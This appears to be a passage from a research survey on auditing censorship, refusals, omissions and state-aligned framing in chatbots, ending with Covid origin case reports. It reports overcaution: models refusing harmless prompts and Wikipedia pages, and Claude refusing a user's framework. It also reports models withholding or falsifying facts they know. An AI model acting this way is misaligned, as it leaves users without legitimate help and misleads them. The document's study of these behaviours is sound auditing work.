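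GPT-4.1 most often declined pages about American politicians, with Joe Biden first, followed by Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. GPT-5's few refusals mostly concerned politics, religion and the social effects of technology.

Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusals on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's showed no such rise. In early September, GPT-5 went from refusing no pages about abortion to refusing 20%, and GPT-4.1 reached 30% a week later. The researchers collected only about ten pages per topic, so each change reflects only a few pages. GPT-5's increase on abortion came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", and its refusals mentioned dangerous procedural details and dosages.

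To rule out chance, Dai and colleagues sent several pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. The model refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated page on skilled workers. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had repeated that page in all the regular runs. If it had been refusing the page three times in four during those runs, it would have been unlikely to repeat it every time, so its behaviour probably changed.

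The cause of the GPT-5 refusals is much less certain. On 3 September, Texas legislators passed a bill allowing lawsuits against suppliers of abortion pills. The researchers suggest the bill may be connected to the refusals, but their only evidence is the timing, and OpenAI announced no change of policy. The refusals would be clumsy safety filtering if the dosage explanation is right, but would suggest legal caution if they were a response to the bill.

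GPT-5 also declined some pages because of possible defamation. One was Wikipedia's article on the "Weinstein effect", which names people accused of sexual misconduct. The model offered a neutral overview instead, so a user could learn about the subject but not who had been accused. Dai and colleagues connect such refusals to "collateral censorship", in which an intermediary suppresses lawful speech to avoid being sued.

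Users rarely ask a model to copy a page, and a model that refuses to repeat an article on medical abortion may still answer a question about it. Asking models to copy pages is therefore better for detecting change than for measuring how much information ordinary users lose.

### Differences by place and language

Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, largely the same team that compared websites with developer interfaces, ran a much larger audit earlier, *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*. They gathered over 700,000 answers from 15 models, using 1,118 sensitive statements and questions in 13 languages. They reached the online models through connections in 12 countries. All the models date from early 2025 or before.

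The study counts refusals as "hard" moderation. Its "soft" category includes disagreement as well as evasion, disclaimers and misinformation. When a user wrote that gay people are a burden to society, Gemini objected and gave its reasons, and the study counted the answer as moderated. Counting both categories, models moderated 52.8% of the hate speech statements but refused only 8.5%. They moderated 17.1% of the statements about politics and 13.3% of those about religion. Reading these totals as refusal rates would greatly overestimate how often the models refused.

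Refusals were most common in German, at 13.3%, about twice the rate in English. Soft moderation was most common in Zulu, at 24.9%. The researchers suggest that models are more cautious in Zulu because they were trained on too little Zulu to judge what is acceptable, though they did not test this. A weak command of the language could also lead models to give vague or irrelevant answers, which the classifier would count as soft moderation.

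The evidence on location is harder to interpret. Connections from Russia had the highest overall moderation rate, 33.0%, compared with an average of 29.8%. But OpenAI and Google did not serve Russia, so the Russian figure excludes GPT-4.1, the model with the lowest rate, while still including Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model with the highest. The mix of available models could explain the gap.

Comparing one model across locations avoids that problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated statements about German politics more than 50% of the time when requests came from India, about 35% from Germany and 29% from Brazil. A rule based on German law should have been strongest in Germany, so this looks more like inconsistency than compliance with local law. The team did not repeat each request, which makes it harder to tell whether the differences last.

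### Needless refusals and guardrails

Other tests measure how often models refuse plainly harmless requests. *XSTest*, which Röttger, Kirk and colleagues published in 2023, has 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to stop, or "kill," a Python program. Meta's Llama 2 refused more than a third of these prompts. For *OR-Bench* (2024), Cui, Chiang and colleagues used language models to generate 80,000 such prompts. They found that models that refused more toxic requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

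These tests measure how precisely a safety filter works. They contain few contested claims, so a model could pass them and still refuse to discuss a disputed vaccine study. They can also miss guardrails, because an audit that switches off or bypasses the filters would not have detected Anthropic's reduction in how often Claude Fable 5 blocks biology requests.

Guardrails need separate audits. In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) tested five text filters: services from OpenAI, Google and Jigsaw; Meta's Llama Guard; and Anthropic's Claude, instructed to act as a moderator. They used about 544,000 comments, tweets and similar short texts, and about 24,000 longer texts, mostly plot summaries of films and television episodes. They looked only at text that the filters should have passed. For the plot summaries,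 this meant films and episodes rated suitable for teenagers.

For each group, the researchers divided the rate of wrongful flags on text about that group by the rate for all text. Claude wrongly flagged about 8% of the longer texts overall and about 25% of those about men, a ratio of roughly three. Text about most of the nine groups was wrongly flagged more often than other text, including text about men and white people as well as women and LGBT people. Straight people and Christians were the main exceptions. Across the five systems as a whole, the ratio was highest for text about non-Christian religions.

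The filters tended to flag text in line with stereotypes, marking text about disability as self-harm, text about sexual orientation as sexual content, and text about non-Christian religions as hate. Part of the gap may come from what happens in the plot summaries rather than whom they describe. To check this, Proebsting and colleagues also tested short template phrases in which only the identity word changes. OpenAI's filter made almost no errors on these phrases for most groups, but it still wrongly flagged phrases with LGBT terms at 3.6 times its overall rate.

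In a sample of 50 short texts that OpenAI's filter had wrongly flagged, 42 were about politics, and the figure for Claude was 35. Many of the texts were argumentative comments, so the filters may have reacted to their tone. The paper does not report how much of the whole collection was political, so it is unclear whether political texts are more likely to be wrongly flagged than texts on other subjects. The result is consistent with Stranisci and colleagues' finding that guardrails flag political opinions that pretraining filters let through.

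Proebsting and colleagues acknowledge that companies have good reason to be cautious, since generated text has contributed to harm. Jigsaw had worked on this problem for years, and its filter performed noticeably better than the others, so companies can reduce the bias without giving up filtering.

### Companies' own tests of even-handedness

Refusals can favour one political side even if they are rare. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025), Anthropic tested for this with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, where each pair asked for the same kind of help from opposite political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether a model answered both requests equally thoroughly and willingly. It rated 97% of pairs as even-handed for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

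For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025), OpenAI wrote about 500 questions, some neutral and others slanted or emotionally charged, on 100 topics. It had a model grade the answers for five faults, including declining to engage without good reason and covering only one side. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had about 30% less bias than its earlier models, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed signs of political bias.

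Both companies chose the topics, wrote the criteria and used their own models as graders. Anthropic published its test so that others could run it, which partly addresses the concern about companies grading themselves. The 0.01% figure is hard for outsiders to assess, and is low partly because most conversations are not about politics. Both companies have since replaced the models they scored.

These tests also measure a narrower kind of fairness than the Board's audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% on them for treating the two American sides alike, but in the audit it wrote every requested flyer against Trump and none against Xi Jinping. The two results are compatible because pairs of requests about American politics cannot show whether a model treats requests about the United States and China differently. The Oversight Board suspects that efforts to appear unbiased made some models reluctant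 to give opinions at all. A model that refuses both sides equally is even-handed in one sense, so Anthropic counted refusals separately.

### Why refusals do not reveal their cause

A model might refuse to write a flyer against the Thai king for at least three reasons. It may have learned to connect criticism of the king with arrests, because so much of the training text about his critics describes their trials. Raters in post-training may have rewarded caution about illegal acts or named people, and the model may have extended that caution to satire. Or the company may have told the model to avoid breaking local laws, as many companies tell their users to do. Even a refusal that mentions Thai law could come from any of the three.

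Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% of critical requests about restrictive jurisdictions, while its Gemini 3 Flash refused none. This difference is hard to reconcile with a single company-wide rule, though Google could have applied a rule to only one of the models. The Board tentatively attributes some of the weaker differences between models to training text and the more consistent behaviour to later tuning.

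Outsiders could narrow down the reasons for these refusals by asking about an invented country. Half the requests would state that insulting the president of Orvania carries ten years in prison, and the other half that it is legal. No training text describes Orvania, so if models refused the first version more often, they would be reacting to the law stated in the request. If they treated both versions alike, the refusals about Thailand would more likely come from something specific to Thailand, either in the training text or in a rule. To tell those two apart, someone would need the company's instructions to its raters and a record of what governments had asked it to do.

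## What answers leave out or get wrong

Omissions are harder to count than refusals. An auditor can recognize a refusal without knowing much about the subject, because refusals look similar whatever the question. To identify an omission, the auditor needs a standard for what a full answer contains, and any short answer will fail a demanding enough standard. For example, a 200-word biography of Joseph Stalin has to leave out almost everything, but most readers would expect it to mention the mass killings.

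To find what an answer leaves out, researchers have compared it with other models' answers, facts written down in advance, the model's own visible reasoning, and web search results. Each method misses some omissions and counts some things that are not omissions.

### Other models' answers as the standard

In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) examined 156,486 answers to the request "Tell me about" followed by the name of a political figure. The requests covered 2,371 people and went to 14 models from the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel, in whichever of the UN's six official languages each model supported.

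The researchers call refusals "hard censorship" and sort them into error messages, stock messages that recur word for word, and refusals that the model composes itself. They assume that errors and stock messages come from guardrails and that composed refusals come from post-training. Refusals made up 3.3% of the answers. Another 8.8% did not match the person's Wikipedia page, and the researchers set these aside as hallucinations, or made-up content. A false biography therefore never counts as censorship in this study, even if the developer's training caused it.

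"Soft censorship" is their term for omission. They measured it in three steps:

1. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, checked each answer against the UN's development goals, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and a list of international crimes. It recorded whether the answer credited the person with advancing each item or accused them of violating it.
2. If at least 80% of the models that described a person correctly made the same point, the team treated it as something a full answer should mention.
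3. Any model that left the point out had committed soft censorship.

GPT-4o, for example, left out an agreed accusation of a crime for 9% of the 310 people in the group born in developed countries outside the United States.

The paper's abstract describes censorship as mostly tailored to each provider's home audience, but the detailed results support this only for some providers. The two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused most often in Russian and about people born in Russia. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others, but both refused most often in Arabic. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries. Many of the other models showed no such pattern. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused questions about Chinese figures but often left information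 out of its answers, so an audit that counted only refusals would have rated it as open.

The results on omission are less certain than those on refusal. The omission rates for China are based on only nine of the 57 Chinese-born figures, because the others had no crime that 80% of the models mentioned. Wenxiaoyan, YandexGPT and Claude had the highest omission rates but also wrote shorter answers, and Noels and colleagues did not correct for length. They acknowledge that a mostly Western panel may exaggerate omissions by other models.

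A more basic weakness of the 80% rule for contested claims is that it can detect an omission only if nearly every other model mentions the point. If 13 of 14 chatbots leave out the small study linking the invented sleeping pill Dormavel to memory loss, the rule flags none of them.

### Facts written down in advance

Pan and Xu avoided this problem by deciding what a correct answer should contain before marking the models' answers. An answer about Gao Yu, for instance, had to say that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. If an answer conveyed none of the key facts, they counted it as completely inaccurate.

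Researchers put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, asking each question in 100 separate conversations. The questions came from Human Rights Watch reports, Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually, and events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, and the American models between 0% and 2.8%.

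The Chinese models' answers were also shorter on average, partly because refusals are short. The table's length figures exclude refusals and come from Pan and Xu's supplement. Ranges show results at different settings for the model's randomness.

| Model | Refusals | Characters per answer, all 145 questions | Characters per answer, 30 less sensitive questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (China) | 60% | 337 | 422 |
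| DeepSeek (China) | 36% | 386–425 | 579–602 |
| Ernie Bot (China) | 32% | 244–251 | 321–325 |
| ChatGLM (China) | 10% | 447 | 457 |
| Llama 2 (US) | at most 2.8% | 318 | 322 |
| GPT-4 (US) | at most 2.8% | 382–390 | 413–416 |
| GPT-3.5 (US) | 0% | 513–518 | 541–550 |
| GPT-4o (US) | 0% | 965–998 | 1,102–1,125 |

When refusals are excluded, the two groups' answer lengths overlap. ChatGLM wrote more than GPT-4 or Llama 2, and much of the remaining gap between the groups comes from GPT-4o, which wrote at length about everything. Comparing each model's own answers across question sets is more informative. DeepSeek's answers to the full set were about 30% shorter than its answers to the less sensitive questions, while GPT-4's were only 6% to 8% shorter.

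About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, the highest rate of any model tested, but the rates for BaiChuan and ChatGLM were about 8%, within the 6% to 10% range of the American models. BaiChuan's rate may be low partly because it refused to answer most of the questions, probably including the ones it would have answered worst.

#### Refutation, avoidance and fabrication

Completely inaccurate answers took three forms. In a *refutation*, the model disputes the question. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China identified him as one, and added that everyone should obey the law. In an *avoidance*, the model answers but leaves out the main point. One answer about internet censorship in China did not mention the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign sites, and praised the government for creating a "clean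 space" online. In a *fabrication*, the model supplies false facts. One answer described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize and died in Chinese custody, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

Only the avoidance is an omission in the ordinary sense, and it is probably the hardest for a reader to notice. Readers of the refutation at least learn that somebody calls Wei an activist, and one search would show them that the story about Liu is false. The fabrication is the weakest evidence of censorship, because models invent biographies for obscure people in every country. A model that had learned little about Liu might have invented his without any instruction to hide information about him.

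#### Rival explanations

Pan and Xu tested whether something other than government rules could explain why the Chinese and American models refused at different rates. If censored Chinese training text were the main cause, a model should refuse much more often in Chinese than in English. All the models they compared refused more often in Chinese, but each model's difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between the Chinese and American groups.

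The gap in refusals was much smaller on the 30 less sensitive questions, which covered subjects such as *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, China's charity law and Mao Zedong. This is evidence against different markets or engineering as the cause, since either should also have made the Chinese models do worse on harmless questions. However, the researchers chose these topics partly by checking that Baidu, a censored search engine, returned information about them. Text about them is therefore probably also more common in Chinese training data, so the comparison does not fully separate a company's rules from gaps in what its model learned.

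ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was the only one released before China's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023. This fits the regulatory explanation, but ChatGLM also came from a university, which may have had different priorities. The study is observational, so it cannot show whether regulation caused the difference.

The questions date from June 2023 and the models from 2023 to early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for newer models. The method is still useful, and later studies have applied similar methods to newer models.

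### From refusal to reframing

In 2026, some Chinese models still refused many requests involving criticism of China. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on harmless political requests and on requests involving criticism of China found in mainstream Western reporting and human rights documents. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the harmless requests and 18% of the critical ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had a compliance rate 64 percentage points lower on the critical requests than on the harmless ones. Moonshot's own filter blocked 55 of the 200 critical requests before the model could answer, which accounts for less than half of that gap. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the critical requests (83%) than with the harmless ones (70%), so its caution applied to politics in general.

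Other models refuse less than their predecessors but give more answers that follow the Chinese government's account. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, tested nine models that can describe pictures, seven of them Chinese. Most trials used photographs on politically sensitive subjects, while others named the subject only in writing. For each subject, the researchers listed the facts that a faithful answer must convey. Claude Opus 4.7 then judged all 21,708 answers, separately scoring refusals, missing or wrong facts, and "state-aligned framing", which meant advancing the government's version of events, for instance by calling the line of tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989 a military parade.

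Over four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, refusals fell overall while state-aligned framing rose:

| Model | Refusals | State-aligned framing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

A search for typical refusal phrases caught 73% of the refusals but only 4.6% of the state-aligned answers. An auditor relying on this search would have concluded that the Qwen models were becoming less restrictive.

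The trend covers one company's small open models, which also changed in size and design between generations. Newer models also wrote answers roughly four times as long, which gives a judge more text in which to find a slant. Framing is difficult to judge, and the three human experts who checked a sample agreed far less about it than about refusals. Measured against their majority verdict, Claude missed more than half of the state-aligned answers but was usually right about those it flagged, so the true rates may be higher.

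Counting missing facts can be a misleading way to audit models for censorship. At least one expected fact was missing or misstated in 84.7% of the answers. The rate was higher for the two non-Chinese models (86.5% in English and 92.0% in Chinese) than for the Chinese ones (82.8% and 84.0%). An auditor who treated every missing fact as censorship would have rated the American and French models as more censored than the Chinese ones. Most of these failures were harmless, because the researchers had usually asked only for a description of the picture, and a model can describe a man standing before tanks without naming the year. The state-aligned answers differed from the others in that they replaced facts. Of their factual failures, 57.0% involved invented or relabelled facts, compared with 12.9% for other answers.

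#### Language or country of origin?

Pan and Xu found that a model's country of origin affected refusals more than the language of the question did. For the opinions that models express, language seems to matter slightly more. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, gave two American and two Chinese models 36,000 writing tasks each, such as letters, reports and plots for novels, on 60 issues concerning the United States or China. Another model classified each text as positive, neutral or negative about the issue. Changing the language shifted these classifications slightly more than changing the model's country of origin. When the language changed from English to Chinese, the share of texts that were entirely positive about a China-related issue rose from 10.9% to 30.2% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 7.0% to 16.7% for Meta's Llama 3.3.

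The two findings are compatible. A company can train a model to refuse a subject in any language, but the tone of an answer may depend more on the model's training text in that language, as Waight and colleagues' work on state media suggests. Yang and colleagues also found that every model they tested, Chinese or not, gave more state-aligned answers in Chinese. Someone who questions a chatbot only in English, even an American one, may therefore underestimate how state-aligned its answers are in Chinese.

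### Reasoning that does not reach the answer

An incomplete answer does not show whether the model lacks a fact or withholds it. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can compare that reasoning with the answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* did this with DeepSeek-R1 in February and March 2025. The researchers asked the model in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives articles that Chinese authorities have suppressed. They used another 20 topics, such as the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal, for comparison.

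Only 12 of the sensitive topics (1.9%) produced an error or a blank reply. For another 72 (about 11%), the reasoning contained at least one keyword from the topic but the final answer contained none. This omission never occurred with the 20 comparison topics. It was most common for topics about the legal system, politics and history, and did not occur for technology or the environment. Many of the affected topics involved criticism of the leadership or calls for collective action.

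DeepSeek-R1 therefore processed a topic and then answered about something else, which looks more like withholding than ignorance. But the measure is crude because the keywords came from the question. A model could repeat the name of a protest in its reasoning without knowing what happened there. The measure also misses slanted answers, since an answer that names the protest but gives only the official version still contains the keyword.

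A second test in the same study tried to establish what R1 should have answered. The researchers gave R1's reasoning to another model, DeepSeek-V3, and compared V3's response with R1's actual answer. R1's answers often left out words such as "transparency", "government" and "facts", and made more use of "innovation" and "enhance", both common in the party newspaper People's Daily. The missing words also included "objective", "dimension", "suggestion" and "improve". V3 might have used these because it was reviewing reasoning rather than answering a question, so some of the difference may come from the test itself.

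Stronger evidence comes from models that sometimes give the facts they usually leave out. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* tested two Qwen3 models with 90 questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models often gave false answers but occasionally gave correct ones. When asked whether their own answers were accurate, they judged nearly as well as an uncensored model, which would be unlikely if they had never learned the facts.

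Later training can restore many of these answers, even when it is unrelated to the censored subjects. In one of the two models, it raised the share of expected facts given across ten attempts at each question from 26% to 73%. The new training text did not contain the extra facts, so they must already have been in the model. The remaining 27% could be absent or still withheld. These percentages do not represent answers about Chinese politics in general, because the researchers chose the questions that one of the models answered least accurately and took the expected facts from an American model, GPT-4.1-mini.

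### Counting claims

Most of these audits look for facts that somebody may want to hide. Models could also unintentionally narrow what people read by repeating the same few points about each subject. Researchers measure this by counting the different claims a model makes.

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, asked 27 models about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, using 200 differently worded requests for each. A model split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims, and software grouped the claims that meant the same thing. The researchers then calculated a measure that ecologists use for the variety of species in a habitat, the Hill-Shannon diversity:

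*D* = exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*)

Here *pᵢ* is the share of all claims that belong to group *i*. If a model makes four different claims equally often, *D* is 4. If one makes up 85% of its claims and the others 5% each, all four still appear, but *D* is only about 1.8 because it depends on how often each one appears. Larger samples turn up more rare claims, so the team also reduced the samples so that each covered about the same proportion of what its source would produce.

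The baseline was up to 40 pages from a Google search for each topic, processed in the same way. Every model was less diverse than the search results, which scored 3,110 on average, 18.7% more than the 2,621 for GPT-5, the best model. This gap is a minimum because the team could not always reduce the search sample in the same way, which understates its diversity.

Diversity rose, however, from one generation to the next in every model family except Qwen, which contradicts earlier predictions that AI would steadily narrow what people know. Giving a model search results increased diversity considerably. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise the most common statements more thoroughly.

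Wright and colleagues also compared the models' English answers about eight countries with Wikipedia pages in English and in the local language. For five countries, the answers reflected the English pages significantly more, and for none did they reflect the local-language pages significantly more. Someone who asks in English is therefore less likely to see a claim that is well known in a country but rarely discussed in English.

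Because the study measured diversity rather than quality, a model that invented a new falsehood in every answer would score well. Some of the variety in the 40 web pages also consists of errors and trivia. The study combined the answers to 200 requests, so it shows what many users receive between them, not how much one person would learn from a single answer or from the first two search results. It also left out obscure topics, where models probably know least.

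#### Valid answers only

*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) measures how much of a list of valid answers a model covers, so that invalid answers don't count as variety. When asked 100 times to write about a famous physicist, leading models named about 6% of the people on Wikipedia's list, most often Einstein. When asked ten times to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, they gave Euclid's proof every time, although mathematicians know at least 200 proofs.

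Nobody suppressed the other physicists or proofs, so Kirsten and colleagues distinguish the variety users get by default from the variety they can get by asking for alternatives. Asking for several answers recovers some of the missing variety, but a substantial gap remains. They accept that a standard answer is often the most useful one. Euclid's proof serves a student well if they need one by tomorrow. They are concerned about cases where alternatives would help someone learn, where the user has asked for them, or where millions of people receive the same example.

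This approach works well for physicists and proofs because people can agree on what belongs on the list, but they disagree about whether a contested claim belongs there. Most chatbots omit the Dormavel study, so whether an auditor finds their answers complete depends on whether the auditor listed it.

### Separating suppression from ordinary incompleteness

A chatbot that leaves memory loss out of the risks of the drug Dormavel may be suppressing the claim, but it may also have omitted it for brevity, had no information about it, or given more weight to larger studies that found no effect. To help tell these apart, an auditor could switch off web search and ask for a longer answer, ask about memory directly, and ask about an equally small study of another drug that nobody argues about.

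| Reason for the omission | A longer answer | A direct question about memory | A similar study of an undisputed drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | Mentions the study | Describes it accurately | Also missing from short answers |
| Lack of knowledge | Still leaves it out | Vague, invented or "I don't know" | Depends on how much text exists about it |
| Justified weighting | Mentions it briefly, or not at all | Describes it and explains why larger studies count for more | Treated the same way |
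| Suppression | Still leaves it out | Refuses, changes the subject or denies that the study exists | Mentioned freely |

These are tendencies, so the auditor would need to ask many questions, each several times, before relying on them. The direct question also hints that the study exists, and a model that has no information about it may simply agree. The auditor should therefore ask for details that the question does not contain, such as how many patients took part. Mixing invented studies with the real ones would show how often the model makes up answers.

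Justified weighting is the hardest to distinguish from suppression, because a developer who wants to bury a claim can always say that the evidence is weak. The best check is consistency: if the chatbot leaves out one small study suggesting harm, it should also leave out an equally small one suggesting that the pill is unusually safe. Pan and Xu made a similar check with less sensitive questions, and Yang and colleagues did so with harmless pictures. In both studies, the models differed mainly on subjects the Chinese government cares about, a pattern that general brevity or ignorance would not easily explain.

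As with refusals, even a consistent pattern of omissions does not show who caused it. To establish that someone chose to leave the information out, an auditor would need the company's instructions to its raters or a version of the model from before the training that changed its answers.

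## Case reports of disputed claims and edited chatbots

Companies rarely let outsiders see both a rule and the date it changed. Two exceptions are Facebook, which in 2021 banned a claim about the origin of Covid-19 and then allowed it again, and xAI, which in 2025 edited the instructions for its chatbot Grok. Reports of such incidents can include details that are lost in averages, such as a rule's exact wording and the company's stated reason for it. A single case can prove that something happened but not how often it happens, and people mostly publish the cases that bothered them.

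### The laboratory claim

On 8 February 2021, after consulting health organisations including the World Health Organization, Facebook added to the list of false claims that it removed from Facebook and Instagram. The additions included the claims that Covid-19 is "man-made or manufactured" and that vaccines cause autism, according to *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020), a page that the company kept updating. Facebook warned that it might remove accounts and groups that kept sharing such claims. On 26 May it stopped removing the claim that Covid-19 was man-made, citing "ongoing investigations into the origin".

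The ban's wording did not cover every version of the laboratory story. A virus researchers had collected from a bat could escape by accident without anyone having made it. The announcement did not mention this possibility, and it does not show whether moderators left posts about it alone.

Official bodies have since disagreed about the origin of COVID-19. In 2023 the US Energy Department joined the FBI in favouring a laboratory leak, while four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured an animal origin, according to GZERO Media's *Lessons from the COVID lab-leak fiasco*. In January 2025 the CIA also favoured a laboratory origin, based only on a reanalysis of intelligence it already held, as Klepper (2025) reports in *CIA now believes COVID most likely originated from a lab*.

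That June, the WHO (2025) published the findings of its advisory group of 27 experts, who thought the weight of the available evidence pointed to animals. China had not shared hundreds of early genetic sequences or details of safety conditions in Wuhan's laboratories. The group's chair said that without such data, a laboratory accident "could not be investigated or excluded" (Reuters, in Shepparton News). Health Policy Watch reports that she called deliberate manipulation of the virus "largely unsupported". In 2026, 23 of the 27 experts wrote in Nature that most peer-reviewed evidence favours an animal origin but that certainty requires more data (University of Nebraska Medical Center, *COVID’s origins*).

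The US government has begun to present the matter as settled. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) describes a laboratory as the virus's true origin. So does the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, which accompanied a release of files in June 2026. One of those files, a 2020 intelligence assessment, found that an accidental leak could have happened at the Wuhan laboratory but did not conclude that one had, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe*.

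| Body | Origin it favours | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| FBI (2023) | Laboratory | Moderate |
| Energy Department (2023) | Laboratory | Low |
| Four other US agencies and the National Intelligence Council (by 2023) | Animals | Low |
| CIA (January 2025) | Laboratory | Low |
| WHO advisory group (June 2025) | Animals | No certainty without more data |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence (June 2026) | Laboratory | Stated as fact |

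Facebook's reversal shows that the company had treated an open question as closed, but not that the claim is true. Facebook cited investigations that were still under way, and the WHO's group still gives little support to the claim Facebook had banned, that the virus was manufactured. The mistake also does not discredit the rest of the list, which included the claim about vaccines and autism.

The sequence also shows that a model would be unreliable if it simply repeated an official position. A model trained to follow the health bodies that Facebook consulted would have dismissed a claim that the US government now asserts. If it were trained to follow the US government today, it would present that claim as settled, even though most of the peer-reviewed evidence does not favour it. A model can avoid both mistakes by reporting who holds which view and how confidently.

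Facebook could correct itself in under four months because its rule named a specific claim and was on a list that staff could edit. The Oversight Board later recommended that Meta reassess each of the 80 Covid-19 claims it was then removing, which was possible only because Meta had a list of them. A ban on "misleading health information", like those in some chatbot policies, doesn't list specific claims for a reviewer to reassess.

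### How models answer the origin question

There is far less evidence on how language models handle the dispute. In *ChatGPT Output Regarding Compulsory Vaccination and COVID-19 Vaccine Conspiracy* (Sallam, Salim and colleagues, 2023), two researchers each asked ChatGPT the same three questions about the virus's origin once, on 14 January 2023. All six answers favoured a natural origin. Only one mentioned that some scientists suspected a laboratory origin, and it added that there was "no strong evidence" for this. When asked openly what it believed about the origin, ChatGPT told both researchers that research was continuing, but it did not mention the possibility that a natural virus had escaped from a laboratory.

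The researchers rated the answers, along with one about microchips in vaccines, 3.7 out of 4 for correctness, clarity and conciseness. Two of their three questions asked whether the virus was man-made, and one of those added that the purpose was to force people to get vaccinated. The test therefore measured how ChatGPT handled a conspiracy theory and mostly left out the possibility of an accident, which some intelligence agencies were taking seriously. All six answers named the pangolin as a possible or likely link between bats and people. Two years later, Klepper listed raccoon dogs, civet cats and bamboo rats as the most likely candidates.

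Newer models seem better at distinguishing deliberate creation from an accidental leak. In Opper's *Was Covid-19 created in a lab?*, a page from 2026, six models all answered no. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the distinction, and Claude called the leak an open question. Grok 4.1 Fast discussed the leak but described the FBI and the Energy Department as outliers with low confidence. It misstated the FBI's confidence and did not mention the CIA. Grok's answer would still have passed an audit for refusals or a check for any mention of the laboratory claim.

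Opper, an AI vendor, asked six models one yes-or-no question and had them discuss it before reaching a verdict, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent answers would be. Models will also argue the other side when asked, as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 did when they gave arguments for a laboratory leak in The Future of Free Speech's test. Neither test was a systematic audit, which would involve asking about a leak and a manufactured virus separately, in many wordings, and comparing the answers with what each agency and scientific group concluded.

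### Hargadon and the vaccine critics

*LLMs and Protected Narratives* (Hargadon, 2026) describes a roughly three-hour argument between Steve Hargadon and Claude about mRNA Covid-19 vaccines. Hargadon had given Claude a framework for sceptical investigation that told it to look for omitted data, conflicts of interest and abandoned follow-up, and then rank possible explanations. He had used the framework on many topics with several models, but this time Claude refused and called it "a conclusion machine".

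After he pushed back, Claude named several failings:

- The US drug regulator had first proposed to release Pfizer's trial documents over decades, until a judge ordered it to do so in months.
- Officials had made claims about transmission that did not survive the Delta variant.
- They had been slow to acknowledge heart inflammation in young men.
- The Lancet had published, and later retracted, a fraudulent paper on the drug hydroxychloroquine.

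Mainstream institutions had already conceded all of these. Claude would not raise other points Hargadon wanted examined, such as the disputed effectiveness of ivermectin, the interpretation of reports to the US vaccine side-effect database, and long-term monitoring for cancer. Hargadon concluded that the model was protecting a favoured narrative. He argued that listing a claim to test it is different from asserting it, and that a model cannot help anyone investigate if it requires proof before listing a claim.

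That distinction is sound, but the evidence for a guarded narrative is thin. Hargadon published neither the full conversation nor the model's version, so nobody can repeat the exchange. To show a double standard, he asked Claude whether it would apply the same framework to Russia's reasons for invading Ukraine. Claude answered that it would, but he doesn't report running that comparison. He also relies heavily on Claude's statement that it had created "differential friction" against some questions, although he accepts that a model cannot observe its own training. If that makes Claude's claims of neutrality worthless, the same applies to its statement about friction, especially since it came after three hours of pressure.

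When Hargadon ran the framework again through Anthropic's developer interface, Claude listed the contested points, proposed tests for them and rated them as weak. He attributes the difference to the company's caution where its brand is at risk, but concedes that the model version, system prompt and framing had all changed too. Even variants of one model can differ considerably. When *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) had models score the credibility of a pseudo-scientific ethnonationalist statement, the average score was 35.9 from GPT-5.1 and 17.5 from GPT-5.1 Chat.

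#### The case for weighing evidence

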